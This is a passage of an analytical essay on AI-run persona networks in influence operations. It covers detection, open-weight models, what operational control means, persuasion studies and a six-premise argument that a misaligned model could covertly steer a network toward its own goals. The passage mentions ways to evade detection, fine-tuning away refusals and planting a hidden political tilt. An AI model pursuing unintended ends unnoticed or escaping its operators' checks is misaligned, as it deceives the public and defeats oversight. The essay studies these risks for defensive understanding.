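Ariyarathne and colleagues' data included the 1,140 accounts of fox8, the network that published ChatGPT's refusals. The fox8 accounts varied their actions about as much as people do, and their content more. Each account may have looked normal on its own, but their resemblance to one another suggested coordination. The researchers report good accuracy overall, but in some campaigns the fake accounts' actions differed little from those of ordinary users.

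Nobody has shown that the method would work on a network like Marta's. The fox8 accounts seem to have followed one simple rule. A model that decides separately for Marta and Pavel may give them less similar habits. But it could also give them the same habits by accident, as in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, where the campaign agents' posts were much more alike than those of ordinary agents.

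An operator who posts less and leaves out links makes a campaign harder to detect, but also gives people fewer chances to see its message. The reduced exposure matters least for operations like the 2025 commercial network, whose personas were meant to stay in conversations for a long time and never go viral.

### What an open-weight model changes

A developer can close an operator's account, but an operator who runs a downloaded model doesn't need one. Ynet notes that no technology company can "pull the plug" in that case.

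A model's refusals are also a weak check. The model learns to refuse during training, so anyone who has its parameters can train it further until it refuses less. Some operators may not need to, since the small models in Olejnik's experiment wrote thousands of political replies without refusing once.

Platforms can still act as a check, because an agent has to log in and post. Meta removed accounts belonging to IntelEye and the Iranian campaign, even though both reportedly ran on open-weight models.

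Platforms lose a source of warnings when an operator uses a downloaded model. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic could send indicators to the sites that carried the videos because it had seen the operator at work. If he had used a downloaded model, those sites would have had to start from the videos, which people could already watch by then.

If an operator rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, that company can still intervene. The Times of Israel reports that both Israeli campaigns used open Chinese technology, while Meta found that the commercial network sent its requests through an AI company's platform. If both are right, that company could have blocked the network's access. Meta doesn't name the company or report whether it did so.

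The remaining protection then depends on where the personas post. Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that Telegram moderates little and publishes no data on what it removes. A network that runs its own copy of a model and posts there might meet no effective check from the model, its developer or the platform.

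## What it would mean for a model to have operational control

A network that meets no effective check isn't necessarily under its model's control. A timer can go on posting a slogan long after everyone has forgotten about it, but it doesn't run the campaign. Control over a persona network consists of four powers:

- setting the aim, which means deciding whose beliefs to change and in which direction
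- choosing the actions, which means deciding which persona does what, to whom and when
- knowing what the network is doing
- being able to stop or change it

Someone who runs three personas for their own cause has all four. Delegation can divide the four among different parties. In the toll example, the client sets the aim, the model chooses the actions, and the operator keeps the passwords and the logs.

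A model has operational control if it chooses the actions and nobody else effectively uses both the power to know what it is doing and the power to stop it. An operator needs both to correct the model, because he can't stop it if he has lost the passwords and won't know when to stop it if he doesn't read the posts. If he reads the posts and lets them stand when he could stop them, he is using both powers, so the model doesn't have operational control even if he never changes a word.

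"Effectively" also means in time. An operator who opens the logs every Monday can correct a slow drift in Marta's opinions, but he can't take back a false rumour that she started on Tuesday and half the town had read by the weekend. The model may therefore have operational control over some kinds of decision and not others.

### Writing, choosing, directing and owning

A model can write a campaign's material, and even its plans, without having operational control. Anthropic found people in three Iranian state-aligned operations using Claude to produce operating manuals, systems of personas and plans for when to post. One of them, linked to an agency of the culture ministry, wrote that the role of its cultural attachés was "not to be the narrator, but the director". Claude wrote much of the plan, but the officials could decide whether to follow it.

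Discretion is necessary for operational control but not sufficient. If the operator reads each of Marta's replies and rejects the bad ones, the model still has the same discretion but doesn't have operational control.

Strategic control is the power to set an operation's aim. A model could run every persona for a year without that power, as an army officer can run a battle without having decided to go to war. The operator behind "Deadshot" kept strategic control by writing the mission into a file.

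Owning the accounts gives someone the right to make decisions, but they might not use it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call this right formal authority and distinguish it from real authority, the effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders own a company but have limited control over its board, and executives may in turn dominate the board. IntelEye likewise owned the accounts its agents used, which shows that it could have stopped them but not that anyone was watching.

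### Four cases that test the definition

| Case | Who chooses the actions | Who knows and can stop them | Does the software have operational control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduler posts queued videos | The person who filled the queue | That person, if he looks | No |
| A recommender algorithm ranks posts for millions of users | The algorithm | The platform's staff, for overall patterns | Possibly, over single rankings |
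| A client gives an advertising agency a free hand | The agency's staff | The agency's staff | No, the agency has it |
| An operator could stop a model-run network but never looks | The model | Nobody, in practice | Yes |

Software doesn't gain control of a process just because a person stops supervising it. The Bangladeshi operator's upload script ran on an outside company's service, so his own computer could be off while the videos went out. For a month, perhaps nobody knew what the channel was showing. But the scheduler had no control, because the operator had already chosen every video and date.

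A recommender algorithm, the program that decides which posts each user of a platform sees first, is a harder case. If it has learned its ranking from users' behaviour, it has discretion, because its engineers can't work out from written rules what a particular person will see. Nobody approves each ranking, but staff can watch the totals and adjust the program. Staff who tracked topics would notice if it began showing complaints about the toll to ten times as many people, but staff who tracked only the time people spent on the site might not. So whether the algorithm has operational control over how prominent a topic is depends on what the staff measure.

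Under this definition, a ranking program could have control over what millions of people see. Some readers will think that is too broad, but the definition doesn't imply that the program has wishes or plans, and it identifies the real problem that nobody is supervising a consequential choice. The case also separates control of a network from control of its audience, since a model can determine everything Marta says while the platform's algorithm determines who sees it.

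When a client pays an advertising agency for favourable coverage of a government and leaves the rest to the agency, the client has strategic control and the agency's staff have operational control, as in many ordinary contracts. The French agency that worked for any political side published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them supporting the country's government, but Anthropic couldn't confirm who had commissioned them. The agency passed little of its control to Claude, because the prompts fixed the layout, exact length and number of links for each article.

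If the staff had instead given a model the client's brief and let it work without supervision, the client might not have noticed, because a client who looks only at results can't tell whether a person or a model is choosing the actions.

### The operator who never looks

An operator who never opens the logs has formal authority over the network, but the model has real authority. The operator can log in and take back control at any moment. Until he does, his off switch has no effect on what the personas do, and he has no information that would lead him to use it.

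Aghion and Tirole explain why a sensible boss might end up in this position. In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project and recommends one, and the boss decides how much effort to put into learning about the options herself. If she learns enough, she picks her own favourite. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's choice, because picking blindly could be worse. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, her expected gain is:

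E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Here B is the value to her of her favourite project, E is the chance that she is informed, and e is the chance that the subordinate is informed. The last quantity, α, is the share of B she can expect when the subordinate gets his way, so it measures how well their preferences agree.

Suppose the model finds a workable action 90 per cent of the time, and its choices are worth 80 per cent as much to the operator as his own would be. If he checks 1 per cent of its proposals, he gets 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 72 per cent of the best possible result. Checking half raises that to 86 per cent, but in the network with 20,000 actions a day it would take about 55 hours of reading daily, a lot of work for 14 percentage points. If the model's choices were worth only 30 per cent as much as his own, the same effort would raise his result from 28 to 64 per cent.

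The better a model serves an operator, the less the operator gains from watching it, and the more likely he is to leave it with real authority. A model can end up with this kind of control without resisting or deceiving anyone.

Besides overload, Aghion and Tirole list urgent decisions and having several bosses as causes. Both could apply to the Iranian opposition network, where the agent held live chats and several users shared it.

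### Where the theory of principal and agent stops fitting

Aghion and Tirole's model belongs to the economics of principals, who delegate work, and agents, who do it. An agent can be a person, a firm or a program. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the classic account by Jensen and Meckling, who divided the costs of delegation into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on assurances to the principal, and a "residual loss" remains because the agent still makes some decisions differently than the principal would. Giving an AI agent more permissions reduces the monitoring but increases the residual loss, since more actions can go wrong.

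The theory describes the operator's lack of information well. He can see that Marta got forty replies, but not why the model picked those conversations. The model has also read thousands of posts that he hasn't. Better logs would help only partly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that even someone who could observe a model's internal states might be unable to infer its intent from them.

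The theory's usual remedies work less well on a model. A client can influence the French agency by promising a bonus or threatening to hire a rival, because the agency's owners want money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that such incentives rely on self-interest, which a model may not have. It also notes that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, not motivation. Incentives won't prevent failures of that kind, such as a model forgetting that Marta has a son.

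One of Aghion and Tirole's trade-offs also weakens when the subordinate is a model. A human subordinate who expects to be overruled has less reason to look for good projects, so a boss may gain by interfering less. Unless a model responds the same way, an operator loses only his own time by overruling it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the theory's account of delegation but replaces its conflict of interests with misalignment and drift. The danger is then that the model's dispositions depart from what the principal specified, even though the model gains nothing from it. This describes the toll example better, because if Marta's complaints become exaggerated because exaggeration draws replies, the operator loses accuracy and the model gains nothing.

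### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have approached control from the other side, by asking when people still control a machine that acts by itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed their answer for weapons that select their own targets. They set two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. If those reasons or facts were different, it would behave differently.
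- Tracing: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do, and understands that others may hold them responsible for it.

A system can give the right answers without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A persona network could have the same fault. Suppose the client settles with the bridge company and wants the complaints to end. Before the settlement, a network that tracks the client's reasons and one that tracks replies would look equally obedient. Once the model is told of the settlement, the personas in the first network will drop the subject, but those in the second will go on complaining as long as people answer.

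This account fits influence operations in two ways. It doesn't treat a person's presence as proof of control, so the clerk who pastes in Marta's replies without reading them adds little control. It also recognizes that people with bad aims can be in control. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and an operator is likewise in control of personas that spread exactly the lies he wanted.

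It works less well as a test of who runs a network from day to day, because it is meant to settle who is responsible. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, an operator who starts a network and never looks at it again is responsible for what it does if he understood what it could do, even if a model has operational control of it. He might not even satisfy the tracking condition, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and he hasn't checked that it is.

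#### Can a doctrine file keep the operator in control?

Baum and colleagues distinguish near reasons, such as the reason to send this reply now, from distant ones, such as plans and values. A self-driving car might brake and merge perfectly but still fail to follow its passenger's wish to get home safely rather than quickly. A doctrine file contains the distant reasons and leaves the near ones to the model.

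They argue that approving each of an agent's actions defeats the purpose of having one, and that people should do more of their oversight in advance. Their example is a research leader whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She writes down rules, values and when the agent must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she reads the logs and the agent's justifications and revises the rules.

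A Russian espionage operation in Anthropic's report worked similarly. AI-driven workflows sent the phishing emails and rebuilt malware that security products had detected, while the human operator intervened mainly to revise the instruction files.

Someone who works like this chooses few actions and approves almost none, but still has control if the inspections catch mistakes early enough to matter. The inspections are essential because an operator who writes the doctrine but never reads the logs has done only the first half of what Baum and colleagues describe.

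### Can a model without lasting aims control anything?

Controlling something usually means steering it towards a goal. One objection is that a model with no lasting aims only makes one choice after another, and so does not control the operation.

But a controller doesn't need a goal of its own. The governor on a steam engine has no goal, and an engineer chose the speed it maintains, yet it controls the engine by closing the valve when the engine runs too fast. A model can also control an operation whose goal someone else chose. If a platform suspends twelve of the model's forty personas, and the model moves their conversations to the others so that the campaign against the toll continues, it is correcting for a disturbance as the governor does, although the model also has to decide how to correct for it.

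The objection holds when the model's choices serve no consistent goal. Suppose the instructions are so vague that Marta attacks the toll on Monday and defends it on Tuesday, and nobody corrects her. The model is making choices, but neither it nor anyone else has operational control, because control requires keeping the actions directed toward a goal.

A model's control is also limited because the model has no aims of its own, and so no reason to keep the operator out. Its control ends when the operator comes back and starts reading the model's output.

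### One model, many sessions

A network's forty personas may run in forty separate sessions, while thousands of other people may be using the same model. As *Inference after coding agents* (2026) explains, a model's parameters don't change during use, so without shared memory files one session has no effect on another. Because its output is partly random, the model can also respond differently to identical input. So it is unclear what "the model" refers to when someone claims that it controls a network.

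The model's parameters can't be the controller by themselves, because the same parameters might also be running a rival campaign in favour of the toll, and nobody would conclude that one controller was running both sides. A single session is too short to be the controller, since it may end after one reply.

A better candidate is the whole system, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory files and any orchestrator. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) similarly describes a language-model agent as including a prompt that defines its identity, the surrounding context, and records of earlier interactions. If all forty sessions read and update a shared record, or one orchestrator directs them, they can act as a single controller. If each session can read only its own persona's file, there may be forty separate controllers and none for the network as a whole.

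On this view the model is replaceable, although a new model given the same files may make different choices. Anyone who can edit the shared files can redirect every persona at once, so an investigator trying to identify who runs a network should find out who edits those files.

Separate sessions can still resemble one another without any contact, because they share the same parameters. This resemblance comes from the model's training and isn't coordination, but it can push a whole network in one direction.

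### Control by the model's maker

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system can be under human control if it tracks the reasons of its designers or of legislators rather than those of its operator. *Governing AI Agents* notes that profit-making companies build the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents by default lack the "single-minded loyalty" to users that the law expects of a human agent. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Phelps and Ranson in which agents shopped online for people with competing interests. The agents that adhered more strongly to their earlier training could override the immediate user's preferences.

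Claude's refusal to name people as militants in the Central African Republic was an override of this kind, but it blocked only one request, and the operator still chose what to do next.

A developer that hosts its model has some power to find out how the model is being used and to stop it, but it loses that power if the operator runs an open-weight model privately. Either way, the developer doesn't set the campaign's aim or decide whom Marta answers. It shaped the dispositions behind the model's choices, which gives it influence but not operational control.

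Someone who deliberately altered a model could gain more control. Suppose a person trains a model to soften its criticism of one construction company whenever bridges come up, then releases it for others to download. That person has chosen some of the personas' actions in advance, much as the Bangladeshi operator did by filling a queue, and the operators who use the model may never notice.

Operators can't always be sure which model they are using. Anthropic found a group that sold discounted access to Claude and secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The swap gave the group influence over every answer its customers received, though Anthropic doesn't report that the group tried to steer anyone's politics.

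A model can also tilt a campaign without anyone intending it. In Olejnik's experiment, the far-left and far-right personas became more extreme in arguments, and nothing suggests that developers wanted this. A model's political leaning, as measured by questionnaire, could have a similar effect, but only where the operator's instructions leave room for it. A model told to oppose the toll will probably do so however it answers questions about road charges, but it might argue more readily with supporters of one party than with supporters of another.

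Such a tilt could be too small to notice. Suppose a network makes 5,000 decisions a day, half about posts by left-wing users and half about posts by right-wing users, and the model is two percentage points more likely to answer the left-wing users. It will answer about 50 more left-wing posts than right-wing posts each day. An operator who checks 50 random decisions should expect a difference of about half a reply, too small to distinguish from chance. If many operators use the same model, the tilt could appear in all their networks, including ones that work for opposing sides.

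None of this gives control to a developer that doesn't know about the tilt and can't aim it at anything. A developer that discovered the tilt and kept it because it suited the company would have more deliberate influence, but still wouldn't choose the campaigns or direct the personas.

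## Whether a persona network reaches and persuades many people

A network may have no audience even if a model generates everything its personas say. Reach is the number of real people who see or hear the network's material. Persuasion is the difference between what those people believe and what they would have believed without that material. A network can also make a rare opinion look common.

Each of these can happen without the others. A thousand residents might scroll past Marta's complaint about the bridge toll and forget it. She might change the teacher's mind in a long private exchange. Forty personas might fill the comments under a local news story, and readers who still support the toll might conclude that their neighbours hate it.

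### Many articles, few readers

Most of the influence content that Anthropic found in 2026 drew little or no authentic engagement. Anthropic rated eight operations on the Breakout Scale, placing one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the low ratings partly reflect how early it caught them. OpenAI likewise found no meaningful breakout when Chinese operators stirred up complaints about American data centres in June.

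The French advertising agency's network, which Anthropic labels GTG-54002, had the largest published output. Its 8,913 articles appeared on about 70 websites under the names of invented journalists. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the material. Anthropic found no sign that any of it spread beyond the network's own activity, which makes it Category Two. Some of the network's followers were also fake, so its follower counts would overstate its audience. The agency had also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, which might have brought in readers later.

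Only GTG-04001, the Russian operation in the Central African Republic, was in Category Four. Radio Lengo Songo, an FM station founded by Wagner, broadcast the operation's material daily, Telegram channels amplified it, and local news outlets carried it. The operators also arranged airtime on the national broadcaster in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for foreign journalists.

Anthropic gives no figure for how many people listened, but the station had been on the air for years before anyone there used Claude to write scripts. In general, Anthropic found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the content. Even then, one Telegram post that matched Claude's text had only about 2,000 views.

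Nimmo, by then at OpenAI, had described the problem two years earlier. Michigan Public (2024) quotes him as saying that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main difficulty, getting the content in front of people credibly. *Cheap Tricks*, a Graphika report (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), also found evidence that production had become faster and larger. A persona network can build its own following, as Iran's agent-run accounts did when they gained nearly 80,000 followers, but a follower count doesn't show how many people saw a given post.

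### Borrowing someone else's audience

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two campaigns that reached people through institutions that looked independent.

In the Iranian operation, "Bogus Bylines", the operators posed as seven invented Western journalists and offered editors articles about the war between the United States and Iran. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms*, they had ChatGPT check each draft against a publication's submission rules, suggest edits and write the email to the editor. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 articles.

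One article reached a local American newspaper, the Port St. Joe Star, through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied it with articles for years. The publisher trusted PeaceVoice and didn't check who the writer was. Another outlet, Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million followers on Facebook, though that is weak evidence of how many people read these articles. Hindustan Times' *Iranian operatives used AI to plant fake stories in US media* reports that none of the outlets appeared to be a major mainstream news organisation. OpenAI could not establish whether the Iranian government was involved, and thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm.

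Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* reports that OpenAI put the campaign in Category Four. The French agency published about ninety times as many articles but reached only Category Two. The Iranian operators' batches of social media comments drew little engagement, but the same operators, using the same model, did better when a real publication carried their work. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that their internal reports appeared to inflate the results with misleading calculations, so those reports don't reliably show how much better they did.

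The Russian campaign "Dark Clark" targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used a fake persona, Mia Clark, to run a think tank called the Social Research Center. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The fake Israeli think tank that OpenAI exposed in August was much cruder. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* reports that 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI sampled from it were copies of real academics' work. Its posts got few views, and OpenAI placed it at the low end of Category Three.

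Dark Clark was the first operation that OpenAI put in Category Five, because politicians in several countries seem to have commented publicly on its claims. During protests in Bolivia in May, the operators spread a fake recording in which an official from the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off the water to La Paz. The government denied this, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI*, a Bulgarian report based on NBC News.

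In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators told their superiors that some schools had complied and sent photographs. OpenAI confirmed that media outlets published articles about the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

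The rating needs careful reading because an official denial proves that a rumour reached the government, but not how many people in La Paz believed it or stored water. The denial may spread the rumour to some people and convince others that it is false. The operators also exaggerated what they had done. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that they asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved.

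In Dark Clark, ChatGPT was used mainly to write and update internal reports, and also to help with fake documents and audio scripts. People hired the researchers and ran the front. So in the highest-rated cases, nothing suggests that a model decided what each persona did, and the audience came from radio stations, newspapers and governments.

### How persuasive a model is in conversation

Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst acknowledge in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* that the direct persuasive effects of the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign were hard to detect. The campaign may still have persuaded some people, since a study can miss a small change, or a large change in very few people. The finding is also weak evidence about the effects of today's models, which can hold a separate conversation with each reader.

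*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, talked with a person or a model that argued for it, and rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

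The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid time to research them. The models still did better:

| Human persuaders | Gain in agreement over the control group, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
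| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models shifted people's opinions by almost 13 points on average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the model and saw what it would have said at points in their earlier conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not increase significantly. In the same experiment, the researchers slowed some of the models to the debaters' pace. A model normally answered in under a second with 294 words. The slowed models waited about 92 seconds and wrote about 55, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

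The researchers think the advantage came from the number of checkable claims, which fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 when they slowed the models. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up.

A covert persona has to pass for a person, so it may lose the speed and volume that made the models superior and end up about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. If Marta answers the teacher within a second with 294 words and half a dozen statistics, she will not sound like a tired bus driver. Participants rated the slowed models as more human. A persona as persuasive as a champion debater would still be very useful to an operator, especially since software can run hundreds of them at once.

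The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more than the control group.

Most of the effect on attitudes faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A campaign would have to hold its conversations close to a vote or keep repeating them, and nobody has established whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

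### A paid participant and a stranger in a feed

Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour to have these conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes in the attitude experiments. Participants had to stay for at least two exchanges, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed a check that they were engaging with the task. This is a sensible way to measure what happens when someone listens, but it doesn't test whether people would choose to listen, which is the stage at which most propaganda fails.

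A stranger has to see Marta's post before she can persuade him, and the platform's ranking software may never show it to him. If he sees it, he can scroll on. If he answers, he can leave after one line, and other people can join in on the other side. He may also have stronger views than someone who signs up for surveys. The average effect on a town therefore depends on how many people make it through every stage:

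share who see the posts × share of those who reply × share of those who stay × effect per conversation

Suppose a fifth of a town's 10,000 adults see Marta's posts, 2 per cent of them reply, and a quarter of those stay for a conversation as long as the ones in the study. If Marta performs like a slowed model and shifts the opinions of those ten people by about 9.7 points each, average opinion in the town moves by about a hundredth of a point.

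Forty personas, each talking to a different ten people, would move it by about 0.4 points. If the effect faded as it did in the study, less than 0.1 points would remain by the following year. Doubling the number of people who reply would double the effect, while making Marta 10% more persuasive would increase it by only 10%. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly write that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass persuasion.

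Averages can also hide a result that an operator wants, such as persuading ten members of a town council. A persona might keep talking to the same people for months, and someone who trusts it may be easier to persuade than a stranger. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only strangers, so their figures don't cover a case like the cloned Iranian activist, whose contacts already knew the man they thought they were talking to.

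### Making a view look popular

A persona network might influence more people by changing what they think their neighbours believe than by persuading them one at a time, which is slow. Marcus and colleagues call the result "synthetic consensus". They argue that people base their views partly on what is normal among their peers, a habit that makes sense only if those peers are separate people.

Comments are stronger evidence of public opinion when different people wrote them. Suppose a newcomer to the town thinks it equally likely that 40 or 60 per cent of residents oppose the toll. She reads eight comments, six against the toll and two in favour. If eight different residents wrote them, each comment against the toll multiplies the odds of the higher figure by 1.5, and each comment in favour divides them by 1.5. The odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, so she should be about 84 per cent sure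 that most residents oppose the toll. If one operator wrote all six comments against the toll, they are no evidence of what the town thinks. Only the two comments in favour count, so she should be about 31 per cent sure that most residents oppose it.

She was wrong about how many people were speaking, but she made no error in reasoning and may not have accepted any argument about the toll.

A few accounts can create such an impression in a small discussion. If a local story has twelve genuine comments, three of them hostile to the toll, seven personas are enough to make the hostile side a majority. With 1,200 genuine comments in the same proportion, it would take 601. Faking a consensus across a country therefore needs either a very large network or many small discussions, each of which has to attract readers.

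Connecticut Public (2025) describes a Chinese operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". It used ChatGPT to write short comments for TikTok, X, Reddit, Facebook and other sites. In many cases it generated both a post and the replies to it, which OpenAI thought was meant to look like organic engagement. A fake conversation can deceive only people who see it, and the attempt is not evidence that anyone's view of public opinion changed.

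A researcher could measure the effect of planted comments by showing the same news story about a toll to two random groups, with the comments added for only one group, and then asking readers whether they support the toll and what share of the town they think supports it. The comments might change readers' estimates of local support without changing their own views. Likes, views and followers don't measure either change. Marcus and colleagues plausibly explain how a false majority could sway people, but they don't estimate by how much.

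### Opinion, attention and consensus

DiResta (2026) accepts in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The published cases support her caution, because the companies that expose operations report ratings, views and followers but don't survey the people who saw the posts.

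Someone worried about swarms could answer that measuring opinion on an issue is too narrow a test. Marcus and colleagues, writing before DiResta, locate the danger in the loss of independent voices. A debate could suffer if supporters of the toll stayed silent because they thought they were alone, even if none of them changed their minds. But they don't dismiss persuasion, and expect swarms to run tests "to discover what persuades".

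In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University discuss their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that spread invented stories about Ukraine's president. They followed the stories through social media and into Google searches because they think Russia now mostly tries to change what people talk about. Searches are better evidence of attention than an operator's own view counts, because a person has to choose to search. But searches don't show whether people believe a rumour, since they may be trying to check it.

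These arguments give good reasons to worry about networks that persuade nobody on the issue itself, but not all of the effects they describe are persuasion. A network that only gets people talking about a false story has captured their attention but hasn't persuaded them. A fake consensus does persuade people if it convinces them that most of their neighbours oppose the toll, because it changes what they believe about their neighbours.

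### When the name fits

A persona network counts as a mass-persuasion channel if its material reaches many real people and changes what many of them believe, either about the subject or about what others think. Evidence of both reach and persuasion has to come from someone other than the operator.

By this standard, the French agency's network fails because it lacks readers. Radio Lengo Songo probably reaches many people, but nobody has published a measure of its effect on them, and it would still be a radio station without personas or a language model. Bogus Bylines and Dark Clark got material to audiences that other institutions had built, but again there is no measure of whether those audiences believed it. Among the networks that agents reportedly ran, the Iranian accounts are a better candidate because they had their own followers. But it isn't known how many of those followers were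 real, how often they saw the posts, or what they thought of them. The engagement count for the 2025 commercial network leaves similar questions open.

No published case therefore meets the standard, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The experiments suggest that a network could plausibly meet the standard if it drew many thousands of people into long conversations shortly before a vote, because models are already persuasive enough in such conversations.

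Platforms are in the best position to find out whether a persona network has succeeded, because they know who saw which posts. After removing a network, a platform could survey users who had seen the network's posts and similar users who had not. It would have to allow for users' earlier opinions, because people who follow an account opposed to the toll probably disliked the toll already.

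## The argument that a misaligned model could use such a network

In every documented influence operation, people chose what the personas were for. A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and operators did not intend, could use a persona network it ran to further those goals. Suppose the model that runs Marta and Pavel has come to oppose AI regulation. Marta still complains about the bridge toll, as the client wants, but she also mocks a councillor who proposes limits on AI in the town's schools. Pavel, who normally talks about fishing, agrees with her.

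For this to do serious harm, six premises have to be true:

1. Operators hand a model the daily decisions about what their personas do.
2. They stop checking those decisions.
3. The model has ends of its own, or acquires them while it runs the network.
4. It can pursue those ends through the personas without anyone noticing.
5. The network moves enough people to matter.
6. Nobody outside the operation stops it in time.

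All six conditions must hold for the same network at the same time. If the operator reads the posts, he can delete Marta's remark about the councillor. If the model has no goals beyond the toll campaign, it won't write the remark, and if nobody follows Marta, the remark will have no effect.

Some invented probabilities illustrate how quickly it becomes unlikely that all the premises hold together as more are added. Each figure in the middle column is the chance that a premise holds for one network, given that all the premises above it hold.

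| Premise | Invented probability | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes the daily decisions | 80% | 80% |
| The operator stops checking | 50% | 40% |
| The model has ends of its own | 5% | 2% |
| It pursues them unnoticed | 40% | 0.8% |
| The network moves enough people | 10% | 0.08% |
| Nobody outside stops it in time | 50% | 0.04% |

The result is one network in 2,500. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model had goals of its own would get one in 250.

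The premises also affect one another, so multiplying separate estimates of their probabilities would be a mistake. A model that can hide its conduct from an operator can probably hide it from a platform too, which makes the last premise more likely, but a network that influences many people attracts reporters and investigators, which makes that premise less likely.

The total risk also depends on how many networks share a model. If 1,000 networks ran on 1,000 unrelated models, the chance that at least one would satisfy all six premises would be about 33 per cent. If they all ran on the same model, and its goals were misaligned either in every network or in none, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. But if its goals were misaligned, about eight networks would satisfy the premises at once.

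Operators have already delegated daily decisions to models, and experiments suggest that human reviewers stop checking carefully. Some operations have run for weeks before a developer or platform stopped them, though no published case shows a persona network persuading many people. The hardest premises to assess are that the model has goals of its own and that it could pursue them unnoticed.

### Telling an end from a means

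An end is what a model is trying to bring about, and a means is something it does to get there. A single action seldom shows whether the model is pursuing it as an end or as a means. Suppose the model, against the operator's orders, gives its persona Marta a second account to agree with what she posts from the first. If it does this to turn the town against the toll, it is disobeying the operator about means but still serving his end.

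Changing the task would help to tell the two apart. If the town scraps the toll and the second account stops posting, the account was probably a means. If both accounts keep attacking the councillor after the client has left, the model probably has an end the client didn't give it.

A goal must also persist across sessions to steer a network for months. Training might leave the goal in the model's parameters, where it would be present in every session. An agent could also acquire the goal during deployment and write it to a memory file that later sessions read.

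### Fake identities in a cybersecurity test

The clearest evidence that a model will invent people without being told to comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding protected data on a simulated computer network. AISI tested seven models on two such networks, in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

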